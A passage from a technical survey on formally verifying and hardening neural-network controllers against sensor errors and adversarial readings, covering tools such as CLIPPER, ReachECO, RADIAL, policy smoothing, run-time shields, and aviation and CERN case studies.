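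The tree grows quickly with the number of actions and steps, which rules out controllers with a continuous range of commands. To get around this, researchers reduced a formation-flying aircraft's commands to 16 combinations, then applied the false readings they found with this simplified controller to the original one. The aircraft came closer together than usual but did not collide, so a sequence of false readings that causes damage with a simplified controller may fail to do so with the real one.

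### CLIPPER and the ARCH-COMP tests

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) extends the methods behind α,β-CROWN from neural networks to whole control loops. Its tool, CLIPPER, builds one graph that links a copy of the controller and a copy of the physical system for each time step. It encloses each curved term in the physical system's equations, such as speed times the cosine of the heading, between two flat surfaces, so that a network verifier can process the physical system like another layer.

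CLIPPER first computes a box of possible states for each step. Within a step it tracks the controller and the plant together, but drops the links between steps and between state variables. If the boxes are too large to prove the property, CLIPPER writes later states in terms of the starting state, which restores those links. It can also split the set of states into pieces, at the start or at a later step. When Akinwande and colleagues allowed 96 pieces on two tasks, splitting only at the start gave final sets with 1.4 to 1.7 times the volume of those from splitting at later steps as well.

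They tested CLIPPER on 12 tasks from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, the yearly comparison that includes the cruise controller from the first section. Sampled runs indicated that four of the 12 specifications are false. CLIPPER computed reachable sets for these four and certified six of the eight specifications that hold, so it handled 10 of the 12 tasks. The table compares CLIPPER's times on the eight true specifications with those of two other tools.

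| Task | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s | 10.0 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 6.1 s |
| Simple car model (unicycle) | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s | inconclusive |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | inconclusive | 20.0 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s | inconclusive |
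| Robot navigation, adversarial training | 4 | 30 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s | inconclusive |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 50 | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |

CORA, an older tool that uses zonotopes, certified five of the eight tasks, so CLIPPER has one more proof. CORA was also faster on the car model and both navigation tasks. The vehicle turns in all three, and Akinwande and colleagues suspect that wrapping makes CLIPPER's boxes looser there. They ran all the competing tools themselves, on versions of the tasks with discrete time steps, so these times can't be compared with those from the official competition.

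CLIPPER can split on the sign of a neuron's input, but it never did so in these tests. The network in the car model has 500 neurons, and only seven had inputs that could be positive or negative in the first pass. Most of the imprecision came from the plant, so a faster network verifier alone probably wouldn't help much on such tasks.

No tool in the comparison solved the quadrotor or the docking task. The quadrotor has 12 state variables, but the docking task has only four and its dynamics are linear, so the number of variables does not fully explain the failures. The docking task combines a wide range of starting positions with a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft.

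The two navigation controllers have the same size and task. Both CLIPPER and CORA verified the adversarially trained one much faster than the other, but one pair is not enough to attribute the difference to the training method.

### Exact readings in the benchmarks

As in the cruise test, the controllers in all 12 tasks receive exact readings, so none of these results covers a false reading. The starting states vary, and the only disturbance with a stated size is a change of at most 0.0001 in the car model's acceleration.

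In the worked example, perfect readings reduce the rule for the half-width to 0.5 · r, so the reachable set shrinks towards zero. A proof that assumes perfect readings would not cover even a small attack on the sensor unless it also allowed a large enough disturbance on the plant. A reading error of up to 0.1 changes the command by at most 0.06, so a plant that stays safe under any disturbance of up to 0.06 per step also stays safe under an attack that causes such errors. The disturbance in the car model is far too small for this argument, because it covers only reading errors that change the acceleration command by at most 0.0001 and leave the steering command unchanged.

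CLIPPER could in principle treat reading errors as additional inputs. The cruise controller uses three measured quantities at each of its 50 decisions, so the proof would have 150 more unknowns, and each would make the reachable sets larger. It is unknown how many of the six proofs would still succeed.

### Controllers with memory

A controller with memory can issue different commands for the same physical state, so a closed-loop proof has to track the controller's stored values as well as the physical state. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) does this exactly for networks that use ReLU.

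Their method pairs each possible starting state with the state it leads to and represents these pairs as a *hybrid zonotope*, a collection of zonotope-like pieces, each selected by a setting of on-off switches. Each ReLU whose input can have either sign adds a switch, and n switches can select up to 2^n pieces. To limit this growth, an engineer can cap the number of switches. The method then assigns the switches to the ReLUs that straight lines would approximate worst and uses straight lines for the rest.

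Given a set of dangerous states, the method can also use the stored pairs in reverse to select the starting states that lead to them and produce the complete dangerous runs.

Zhang and Xu tested this on two carts connected by springs and dampers, with a controller that has eight memory values. They computed the reachable sets up to step 5, when nine ReLUs needed a switch. At 0.1 seconds per step, the computation covers less than half a second of motion. They varied the starting states but not the readings.

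The plant in this test is a recurrent network with four memory values, which Zhang and Xu trained to imitate the carts. The sets are exact for the two networks together, but they do not account for the difference between the trained plant and the carts' equations of motion.

### Controllers that use a camera

A closed-loop proof also needs a model of the camera, because no short equation gives the camera image for each position of a car. One option is an image generator, a network that produces an image from the distance to an obstacle and a few numbers that represent other variation. An engineer can connect it to the controller to form a single network that turns a distance and a speed into a braking command.

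In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems Using Composition and Unrolling*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) analyzed the controller and physical system of an emergency braking system together. They divided all combinations of distance and speed into 10,000 cells. They ran 5,000 simulations per cell to look for crashes, then tried to prove that the cells without crashes were safe. With a controller that made 20 decisions per second, they could join at most three steps into one network for the verifier. This left 3,868 cells with neither a crash nor a proof.

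Akinwande and colleagues returned to these cells with CLIPPER and settled 1,116 of them. About 1,100 of those appear to follow from simple physics, because the car in the model loses speed through drag and stops in time even if the controller never brakes. Only a few dozen proofs involved the camera network, and more than a quarter of the original cells are still open, so the result is weak evidence of progress on camera-based control.

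These proofs also cover only the images that the generator can produce when its four extra inputs are each between −0.01 and 0.01. A dirty lens, low sun or an adversarial patch on the road may produce an image outside this set. The proofs do not cover the patch attacks described earlier unless the generator can also produce images of the patches.

An engineer can avoid modelling images by treating the camera and its network as one sensor that measures distance with an error of at most ε. The proof then works like the example with δ. But the engineer still has to establish ε, and a limit measured on ordinary roads does not hold under attack. For example, the umbrella that fooled the tracking drones made the person seem several times as far away as they were.

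### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

A failed proof shows where the reachable set includes unsafe states, but the decision that needs correcting may have come several steps earlier, as with the car that approached an obstacle too fast to stop. Retraining the network can fix that decision but introduce new mistakes elsewhere. ReachECO, a method from Kresse and colleagues, instead uses the failed proof to change only selected decisions. It works for controllers that divide the state space into cells and give one command per cell.

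ReachECO computes reachable sets forwards until one leads to danger. It then tries other commands at that step. If none helps, it goes back one step and looks for commands that stay safe for two steps, then three, and so on. It also records states from which no available command can prevent a crash, so it can steer away from them earlier. Several repairs may involve the same cell, so a solver then looks for one command per cell that satisfies all of them.

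In a cruise-control test with a car ahead at constant speed, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. The proof covers about 96% of the tested situations in which braking can still prevent a crash. Repair and verification together took about 19 seconds per controller, and the repairs changed about 13% of the cells. When the states that make a crash unavoidable were known in advance, these figures fell to 2 seconds and about 8%. The controllers' average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 after repair, so the repairs did not make them overly cautious.

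ReachECO also repaired and certified three controllers for spacecraft docking, the kind of task on which every tool in the CLIPPER comparison failed. Unlike the controllers in that comparison, these issue a constant command in each cell, which makes their behaviour much easier to bound. Choosing a controller that is easy to verify may be more effective than waiting for a stronger verifier.

In a third test, a car controller caused no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier reported possible danger after three steps. ReachECO made the controller provably safe in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. The simulated runs had almost never entered several of these cells. The original commands in those cells may have been rare mistakes that simulation missed, or they may have been safe and the verifier's over-approximation too loose. The repaired controller is proven safe in either case,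 but some of the changes may have been unnecessary.

These proofs also assume exact readings. A small reading error can make the car appear to be in a neighbouring cell with a different command, so a proof against attacks would have to cover the command of every cell that a false reading could indicate.

### When the plant model is wrong

A closed-loop proof holds only for the plant model it uses, and even a modest change to that model can matter, as it did for Tran and colleagues' cruise controller.

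A proof can allow for such differences if it covers a range of plants. In the worked example, suppose the plant's coefficient can take any value from 1.0 to 1.2, rather than exactly 1.1, and can change at every step. At worst, the half-width then goes from r to 0.6 · r + 0.06 in each step, and x stays within 0.15. The same calculation shows that the controller tolerates any coefficient up to 1.54. At 1.6, the controller can't correct deviations fast enough, and reading errors add up without limit.

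Some errors change the form of the equations. If each command arrives one step late, the example becomes

x(t+1) = 1.1 · x(t) − 0.6 · (x(t−1) + δ(t−1))

and x can reach about 0.26 instead of 0.12. The system is still safe, but a range of coefficients in the original equation does not include this case, so the engineer has to think of the delay before starting the proof.

Wang and colleagues handle model errors by adding a block that represents everything the plant equations leave out. They assume a limit on the block's output for a given size of its input, and the proof covers every behaviour within this limit. This also works for a plant model learned from data, if someone can bound its error. Measurements on a dry road may give a limit that fails on ice, and no calculation with the model can reveal this.

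Dividing time into steps introduces another error. Akinwande and colleagues approximate the continuous equations with Euler's method, which assumes that all rates of change stay constant during a step. For the cart with a rotating weight, they list a step length of one second. At that length, the system leaves the safe range by the third step from every allowed starting state, whatever the controller does. The listed value is probably a misprint, because CLIPPER and four other tools certified the task for 20 steps. The example also shows how strongly a result can depend on the step length.

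A proof that models time in discrete steps also leaves out what happens between them. At 30 metres per second, a car whose controller makes a decision every 0.1 seconds travels 3 metres between decisions. Kresse and colleagues account for this by bounding every state the system can pass through before the next decision.

Model error limits the value of a closed-loop proof, but a proof that allows for it makes physical testing easier. Engineers can measure the plant and check whether its behaviour stays within the assumed limits, instead of having to test the controller against every sequence of false readings, which is impossible. In the worked example, they would need to establish that the coefficient never exceeds 1.54 and that commands arrive on time.

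## Robust training, statistical guarantees and run-time checks

Many networks are too large, or run for too long, for the proofs in the last two sections. Engineers can instead train a network to resist attacks, estimate its failure rate from random runs, or add a check that intervenes during use.

### Training against attacks and against bounds

In *adversarial training*, an attack searches for a harmful change to each observation, and the program then adjusts the weights so that the network responds well to the changed observation. The CERN network was fine-tuned this way. A network learns only from the changes that the attack finds, so a different attack may still succeed. The search also slows training, because an attack with ten gradient steps computes ten extra gradients per observation.

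RADIAL, the method of Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, replaces the search with computed bounds. For networks that estimate the value of each action, it uses interval arithmetic to find the lowest and highest estimate each action could receive if every pixel shifted by up to ε. Training then adds a penalty for each alternative to the chosen action:

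penalty = difference in value · max(0, highest value of the alternative − lowest value of the chosen action + margin)

The margin is half the difference between the two actions' values. Suppose the network values braking at 10 and coasting at 6, with possible ranges of 8 to 12 and 4 to 9. The penalty for coasting is 4 · (9 − 8 + 2) = 12, and it falls to zero once the braking range is at least 2 above the coasting range. If the network valued coasting at 9.9, the same overlap would add only a very small penalty, because the wrong action would do little harm.

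The table shows average scores in two Atari games. DQN and A3C are standard training methods, and SA-DQN is the low-sensitivity training method from Zhang and colleagues (2020). Budgets are measured in grey levels out of 255.

| Game and training | No attack | Attack, 1 level | Attack, 3 levels | Attack, 5 levels | Worst-case estimate, 1 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner, DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
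| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 | 0 |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 | 45,770 |
| Pong, A3C | 21 | 21 | 21 | −17.9 | −21 |
| Pong, RADIAL-A3C | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |

RADIAL-DQN took 17 hours to train, compared with 35 for SA-DQN. But robust training can lower the score when there is no attack. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, that score fell from 5,566 to 4,724.

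### Why a good score is not a guarantee

The ordinary A3C network won every point of Pong under attacks of one and three grey levels, but the estimate in the last column of the table suggests that it is not robust. To compute this estimate, Oikarinen and colleagues list every action that the bounds cannot rule out at each step, and make the controller take the one it ranks lowest. Under this rule, the same network lost every point at one grey level.

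The estimate can err in both directions, so it is not a proof either. Loose bounds may include actions that no attack could cause, which makes the estimate too low. Choosing the lowest-ranked action at each step can miss a more harmful sequence, which makes it too high. In a short test on the game Freeway, the estimate matched an exhaustive search at three of five budgets. At the other two, it was too high in 3 of 40 runs.

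The attack was weak because it tried only to change the action, not to lower the score. In Freeway it sometimes raised the score slightly. The tests on simulated robots used an attack that seeks the largest change in action. In the experiments described earlier, this kind of attack did far less damage than learned attacks. Oikarinen and colleagues mention 13 published defences for image classifiers that stronger attacks later defeated.

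Robust training based on output bounds is commonly called "certified defense", but it gives no certificate for new data. An engineer can recompute the bounds for each new observation, but some observations will fail the check. For RADIAL-DQN on RoadRunner, the bounds ruled out any change of action at 99.4% of steps. If the failures occur at random, a run of 100 steps has only about a 55% chance of passing the check at every step.

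### What passing tests can establish

Random testing supports a precise claim if the runs are independent and the tester draws them from the conditions of use. If a system fails with probability q per run, it passes n runs with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that n successes leave plausible:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
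|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

If no failures occur in a large number n of independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability is about 3/n. One failure raises it to about 4.7/n. To support a claim of less than one failure per billion hours at the same confidence level, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles would have to drive continuously for about 340 years without a failure.

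The count n refers to whole runs. The 50 decisions in one run of the cruise controller depend on each other, so they count as a single trial. If engineers retrain the network after a failure, they have to restart the count from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different controller.

The limit applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. The cruise controller from the first section, which fails only when all 50 distance readings are too long, would pass any realistic noise test but still fail under attack. If the tester includes a particular attack in every run, the resulting limit covers only that attack.

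### Smoothing one image and smoothing a sequence

*Randomised smoothing* extends a statistical test to attacks that nobody has tried. The engineer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input. If an attacker shifts an image by much less than σ, the noisy images have nearly the same distribution with and without the attack, so the network's answers can't change much on average.

In a control loop, the attacker can react to the noise. If the noise makes the car ahead seem further away and the controller brakes late, the attacker can infer the direction of the noise from the late braking and choose the next false reading accordingly. The shift then depends on earlier noise, so the attacked readings no longer follow the original bell curve moved by a fixed amount. The proof for a single image assumes a fixed shift, so it does not apply here.

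Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the formula for one image still holds. For the worst possible combination of controller and environment, an attacker who adapts can do no more harm than one who spends the whole budget on a single value in the first observation. If a run succeeds with probability p under the added noise alone, then under any attack of total size B it succeeds with probability at least

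Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and B is the L2 norm of all the changes in the run together. Suppose a controller succeeds in 9,900 of 10,000 noisy runs. With 95% confidence, p is then at least 98.8%, and the formula gives:

| Total size of the attack | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|
| none | 99% |
| 0.5σ | 96% |
| σ | 90% |
| 2σ | 60% |
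| 3σ | 23% |

The guarantee covers the whole run, even if individual actions change. It doesn't require access to the network's weights or equations for the plant, and during use the controller only has to add noise to each observation. But the success rate comes from sampled runs, so the guarantee applies only to the starting conditions and environment that the tester sampled.

Long runs are a problem because B grows with the number of readings. If each of the cruise controller's 50 distance readings may be wrong by 1 metre, B is √50, or about 7.1 metres. To guarantee the 90% in the table, the engineer would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 7.1 metres to every reading, and the controller would still have to succeed in 99% of runs with that noise.

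Kumar and colleagues found the same limit in Pong. In a version that ends after one point, usually about 100 steps, the guaranteed average score for the smoothed controller was higher than the score of an ordinary controller under an actual attack. In the full game, played to 21 points, the guarantee was no longer useful. The formula accounts for the possibility that a single false reading spoils all later rewards, but each point in Pong depends only loosely on the one before. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes using optimisation to calculate a lower bound on the average reward directly.

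### Certificates for each step

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, smooth each decision separately. At every step, their controller averages the network's value estimates over 10,000 noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. If v1 and v2 are the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, no attack with an L2 norm below

r = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(v1) − Φ⁻¹(v2))

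can change the action. More noise increases σ but usually brings v1 and v2 closer together, so the best σ depends on the network. For a RADIAL network playing Freeway, the best choice tested was σ = 1, which gave a certified radius of 1.6. An attacker could change two pixel values from 0 to 1, or many values by less, without affecting the action.

The radius varies during a game. In Pong, it is small while the ball moves towards the opponent and large as the ball approaches the controller's own paddle. A small radius is not always dangerous, because at some moments the choice of action hardly matters.

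Wu and colleagues bound the score of a whole run by searching through every sequence of actions that an attacker might cause. With a budget of 1.2 per step and σ = 0.75, the RADIAL network was certified to score at least 2 points in a 200-step run of Freeway. This certificate covers one starting state in a game without randomness. The search took between a few hours and five days, and its running time grows exponentially in the worst case. Some networks with equal scores under attack had very different certificates.

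The confidence for a whole run can also be much lower than the 95% confidence of each step's certificate. Wu and colleagues give it as 0.95^N, where N is the number of steps the attacker can affect. They argue that N is usually small, but their threat model allows an attack at every step, and over 200 steps the confidence falls to about 0.00004. Requiring 99.975% confidence at each step would correct this, but would widen the margin of error by about two thirds. Kumar and colleagues made this correction in one of their tests.

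Speed is another obstacle. Processing 10,000 noisy copies took 2 to 9 seconds, while the cruise controller has to decide every 0.1 seconds. Using fewer copies would be faster but would make the average less certain.

### Detecting and repairing false observations

A run-time check can correct a trained controller's input without changing the controller. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) uses two recurrent networks to do this. The first, a detector, learns to compress and reconstruct normal sequences of observations. It raises an alarm if any value in the latest observation differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold. When that happens, the second network, a denoiser, replaces the observation with an estimate of the true one.

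Xiong and colleagues train the denoiser on attacked observations that they create from recorded data, so training doesn't risk a robot falling. They report that the method works about as well as adversarial training against four kinds of attack on simulated robots, and that it doesn't reduce performance when there is no attack.

The attacker can change the observations that both networks receive, including the earlier ones they use for comparison. Suppose a detector for the cruise controller flags only sudden jumps of more than half a metre in the distance. An attacker who adds 0.1 metres more to each reading than to the last can build up an error of 5 metres over 50 decisions without triggering the detector. A lower threshold would catch smaller changes but also cause more false alarms. At ten decisions per second, a false-alarm rate of 1% means six false alarms per minute.

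A second source of information helps more. In this example, the false distance grows by 1 metre per second relative to the true one, which contradicts an unaltered measurement of relative speed, so the attacker has to falsify both consistently. The replayed heartbeats in the hospital experiments show that attackers can do this.

Computed bounds can also guide decisions during use. CARRL, one of the methods that Wu and colleagues tested, calculates the lowest value each action could receive under any allowed reading error, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. It suits only systems with few inputs, and its bounds apply to the network's estimates of these values, which may be wrong even with perfect readings.

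### Shields and fallback controllers

A *shield* blocks commands that could lead to danger. In a common version, the Simplex architecture, a simple verified controller takes over from the network while it can still keep the system safe. The proof covers the fallback controller and the switching rule, so the network can be any size.

The car in the earlier example approaches a stationary obstacle at 30 metres per second and needs 75 metres to stop. Suppose the fallback brakes fully, the network can accelerate the car by at most 2 metres per second squared, and the shield checks every 0.1 seconds. Before the next check, the car could travel 3 metres and speed up to 30.2 metres per second, from which it needs 76 metres to stop. The fallback therefore has to take over about 79 metres from the obstacle. If it does, the car stops in time whatever the network commands, provided the brakes work as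 assumed.

If the distance reading could be up to 5 metres too long, the engineer can move the switching point to 84 metres. Without a limit on the error, the guarantee fails. Suppose an attack makes the obstacle seem 3.4 times as far away, as in the umbrella example. The shield then reads 79 metres when the true distance is 23 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 25 metres per second despite full braking.

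A separate radar for the shield would prevent this if the attack affects only the camera. If the shield uses the shorter of the two distances, an attacker has to falsify both sensors' readings to hide an obstacle, but only one to make the car brake for no reason. Fog, a software fault or the failure of a shared power supply might also affect both sensors at once.

A fallback must also have a safe state that the system can reach. A car can usually stop, although sudden braking on a motorway is itself risky. An aircraft in flight doesn't have that option.

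### Choosing a method for a large model

| Method | When it acts | What a good result supports | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | before use | The attacks tried do less damage | slower training |
| Training against bounds | before use | The action cannot change at observations that pass the bound check | bounds become loose in large networks |
| Random tests | before use | Failures are rarer than about 3/n in the sampled conditions | many independent runs |
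| Policy smoothing | before and during use | With stated confidence, a minimum success rate under any attack of total size B | noise makes control worse |
| Detection and denoising | during use | The attacks tried do less damage | false alarms and missed attacks |
| Fallback controller | during use | The system stays safe if the plant model and the limit on sensor error hold | unnecessary interventions |

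Random tests, policy smoothing and fallback controllers don't depend on a network's internal structure, so engineers can apply them to large robot models such as OpenVLA. But the experiments by Kumar et al. and Wu et al. used much smaller networks, so they are only indirect evidence about models of this size.

Smoothing is also badly suited to patches, the most common attack on these models. Suppose a patch covers 5% of a camera image with 224 by 224 colour pixels and values from 0 to 1, so that it changes about 7,500 values. If the typical change is 0.3, its L2 norm is 0.3 · √7,500, or about 26. Noise with a standard deviation of 26 would completely hide the image, and this calculation covers only one frame.

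Random testing is still possible, but physical trials are slow. A robot arm that completes all 50 of its test runs could still fail almost 6% of the time, even without an attack.

Whatever the size of the model, a fallback controller could stop the arm when a separate sensor detects a person nearby. This would protect against a collision, but not against the misspelled instruction that made a robot put the bowl on a plate instead of the stove. Every movement in that run could be physically safe, so a shield would need a specification of which object belongs where to catch the error.

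## Verification in industrial projects and in the rules for approval

Before engineers can prove anything about a real product, they have to specify what it must do (the property) and how much error its inputs may contain (the perturbation budget). Companies and laboratories have done this for aircraft bearings, satellites, cooling towers and cars. These choices largely determined how useful the proofs were.

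### The remaining life of an aircraft bearing

Collins Aerospace, a supplier of aircraft equipment, trained a convolutional network to estimate how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. The network takes a window of recent sensor measurements as input, and maintenance staff on the ground use its estimate. The company and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied how formal methods could help get such a network approved. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023) summarises the results.

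The output is a number, so the properties limit how that number may change. Collins also entered its networks in VNN-COMP, where Ladner and colleagues describe three kinds of property:

- *Robustness*: between 2 and 16 inputs in a recorded window change by 5% to 40%, and the estimate must stay close to the original.
- *Monotonicity*: readings shift in one direction by 5% to 20%, and the estimate must move the right way. Stronger signs of wear, for example, must not lengthen the estimated life.
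- *If-then*: whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges, the estimate must lie in an expected range.

Monotonicity is useful because an engineer can specify it without knowing the correct estimate. Suppose the network estimates 200 hours of remaining life for a bearing, and 205 hours when the vibration readings are 10% higher. This satisfies a robustness property that allows a change of 20 hours, but it violates monotonicity because higher vibration should not increase the estimate.

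Ideally these properties would hold for every possible window. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replaced each of these global properties with local ones around the points of the test dataset. They combined over-approximation with a simulation-based search for counterexamples. They left the justification for this replacement to future work.

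A proof would also cover only input changes within the budget. If a sensor's calibration drifts, all of its readings in the window shift, and there could be more than 16 of them. The wide range from 5% to 40% is convenient for comparing tools, but a company seeking approval would have to justify one figure based on the errors its sensors make.

EASA concluded that formal methods, supported by statistics, can help check data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models. The report recommends no particular tool.

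### A satellite monitor with unverified preprocessing

Satellites turn by speeding up or slowing down a spinning disk called a reaction wheel. Friction in the wheel can give early warning of a failure. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) studied a monitor that checks for four types of fault, A to D, each with three levels of urgency. Conventional code first condenses the measurements into histograms of changes in friction. Two small networks with ten hidden neurons each then use the histograms to detect faults C and D.

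The team chose the disturbances with experts on the equipment: three types of random noise, a slow drift from sensor wear, a change of scale and missing data. They measured most of them by the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(signal power / disturbance power)

If every reading is 2% too high, the disturbance has 0.02² = 0.0004 times the power of the signal, a signal-to-disturbance ratio of 34 decibels. The tests went down to 20 decibels for changes of scale (an error of 10%) and 35 decibels for the other changes, because the classifier was never robust below those levels.

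The team verified the networks with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Because the networks were small, Marabou always found a proof or a counterexample. But no available tool could analyse the preprocessing code, so the team disturbed each recording ten times, ran the preprocessing on all ten versions, and noted the lowest and highest value in each histogram bin. Marabou then checked every histogram between these limits.

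The proofs are exact for the histograms they cover, but the result for the whole monitor is partly statistical because a real disturbance could produce a histogram outside the limits. For a continuous quantity, an eleventh random sample falls outside the range of the first ten with probability 2/11, or about 18%. The chance may be lower here because small disturbances often give identical histograms, and Longuet and colleagues found that the limits changed little after ten runs.

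The verification result also depended on which errors the team counted. Changes of scale above 2% often altered the label, but many of these errors only confused one level of urgency with another. The networks were much more robust when the team checked only whether the monitor still detected the fault. A ground crew that has to decide how soon to act needs the stricter check, which also requires the correct level of urgency.

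Longuet and colleagues also looked for regions in which the label is certain. For fault C, they found simple conditions on the histogram that guarantee the labels "no C", "C1" and "C3", where the number is the urgency level. The conditions did not cover 1.3% of the "no C" examples and 11% of the C1 examples. They found no such conditions for C2 or any level of fault D. A monitor in orbit could test these conditions on each new histogram and report when the label is not guaranteed.

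### Requirements at CERN

Cooling towers at the Large Hadron Collider offer an example of a property that is easy to state but limited in scope. In one CERN project, a neural network imitates a model predictive controller, which simulates the plant some way ahead and picks the best commands. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (2025), explain how engineers checked whether the network can use a given range of fan speeds, from v_min to v_max. They gave the verifier the opposite claim:

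for every allowed input x, the fan speed is below v_min or above v_max

If the verifier proves this claim, the network never uses that range, which may be a fault. A counterexample is the better result here, because it is an input for which the network does use the range. The check does not establish that the fans reach the right speed at the right temperature.

A requirement such as "the water must never exceed 60°C" needs a closed-loop proof. Fink and colleagues describe a workflow in which a safety engineer writes the requirement, a control engineer turns it into limits on measured quantities, and a specialist in formal methods translates those limits into logic. The three often have to repeat the process, because the same words mean different things in their fields.

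Careful specification can help even before the proof begins. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) describes how CERN checked the conventional safety program that keeps people away from particle beams at GSI, a German accelerator laboratory. Separate teams wrote the requirements, the program and the proofs. Formalising the requirements removed ambiguities, and the developers then corrected the program wherever it differed from the requirements. Engineers can rarely fix a neural network by correcting a single line, so they have to retrain it or use a repair method such as ReachECO.

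### Lane keeping, parking and collision avoidance

In a lane-keeping study, researchers tested three neural controllers using a set C of safe states in which a suitable steering command can always keep the car. The property to prove covers a single step:

for every state in C and every allowed disturbance, the network's command leads to another state in C

A network verifier can check this as a set of limits on inputs and outputs. It found counterexamples for all three controllers within minutes, even when their ordinary performance matched that of the conventional baseline controller. A counterexample means that the safety argument based on C fails, though the car does not necessarily leave its lane, because a later command might bring it back into C.

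The choice of disturbances mattered here too. A lane-keeping system senses the path ahead, so the researchers treated the coming stretch of road as known. If the verifier allowed the road to curve arbitrarily at every step, it would report failures on roads that do not exist. Using this preview of the road reduced these false alarms.

Bellotti, Berta and colleagues also used Marabou in *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, but their results are much weaker as proofs. Their simulated car receives 61 distance readings from a laser scanner, plus signals from the vehicle, and the network reads the last five sets of inputs. The team picked three difficult moments from successful runs and defined two dangerous commands for each. With parked cars on both sides, for example, one dangerous command was at least 90% throttle with a sharp left turn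 and almost no braking.

Marabou confirmed that the network gave none of the six dangerous commands. However, each check covered one exact recorded input, so running the network once on that input would have given the same answer. For noisy inputs, Bellotti and colleagues drew 1,000 random versions at each noise level and checked them one at a time. In one test, 11% led to the dangerous command. This is useful evidence of a weakness, but the successful checks don't show how the network behaves on inputs between the samples. The team leaves proofs over ranges of inputs to future work.

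The team also set the limits on the commands by trial and error in the simulator. A command of 89% throttle with the steering fully to the left would pass the check, although it could be just as dangerous as one that fails. At high noise levels the car often stayed still, which the team considers safe because the system could then ask the driver to take over.

Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reports a more informative use of Marabou, on a Boeing network for avoiding other aircraft. The network always turned away when both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, but not when the other aircraft approached head-on at the minimum distance. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues (2021) had earlier used another verifier on two Boeing systems, looking for the conditions under which the systems are safe and for counterexamples outside those conditions.

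| System | Property | Result | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing life (Kirov and colleagues) | Estimate changes little, and in the right direction | Tools could check it near test points | Windows between the test points |
| Satellite monitor (Longuet and colleagues) | Label stays the same under chosen disturbances | Proved for many small disturbances, refuted for larger ones | Exact effect of the preprocessing |
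| Cooling tower (Fink and colleagues) | A range of fan speeds is reachable | Written as a network property that a verifier can check | Temperature over time |
| Lane keeping | Each command keeps the car in the safe set | Refuted for all three controllers | Whether the car actually leaves its lane |
| Parking (Bellotti and colleagues) | No dangerous command | Held at three recorded moments, failed for some noisy inputs | All inputs between the samples |
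| Collision avoidance (Cofer) | Turn away from a nearby aircraft | Held for the same direction, refuted head-on | Whole encounters |

The projects set their budgets in very different ways. The satellite and parking teams increased the disturbance until the network failed. This measures how much error the network tolerates, but it supports a safety argument only if someone also shows that real errors stay below that level. The budget for the CERN crystal monitor, described in the earlier section, has a better basis because it starts from the measured noise of the detectors.

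### What aviation authorities ask for

Developers of conventional aircraft software trace each part of the code to a requirement and test until every part has run. Neither check can reveal whether training has introduced unintended behaviour in a neural network because, as Cofer points out, a single weight does not correspond to any requirement, and a few inputs are enough to run all of the network's code. This gap probably explains why aviation has taken more interest in formal proofs than most other industries.

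EASA's main guidance on machine learning is a concept paper, updated in 2024 with a second issue. It sets objectives for approval but does not prescribe one method for meeting them. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project on approving machine learning, says that several areas still need research to find workable methods. In the ForMuLA project, EASA and Collins identified some formal methods as an efficient "means of compliance", a way to show that a product meets an objective. A proof can therefore count as evidence, but EASA does not require one.

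The guidance is also not yet binding law. MLEAP's results feed into EASA's rulemaking task on artificial intelligence, RMT.0742. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07, its first proposal under this task. MLEAP's three test cases were speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones, and the inspection of aircraft from images. Only collision avoidance uses just a few physical quantities as inputs, which makes it by far the easiest of the three to specify.

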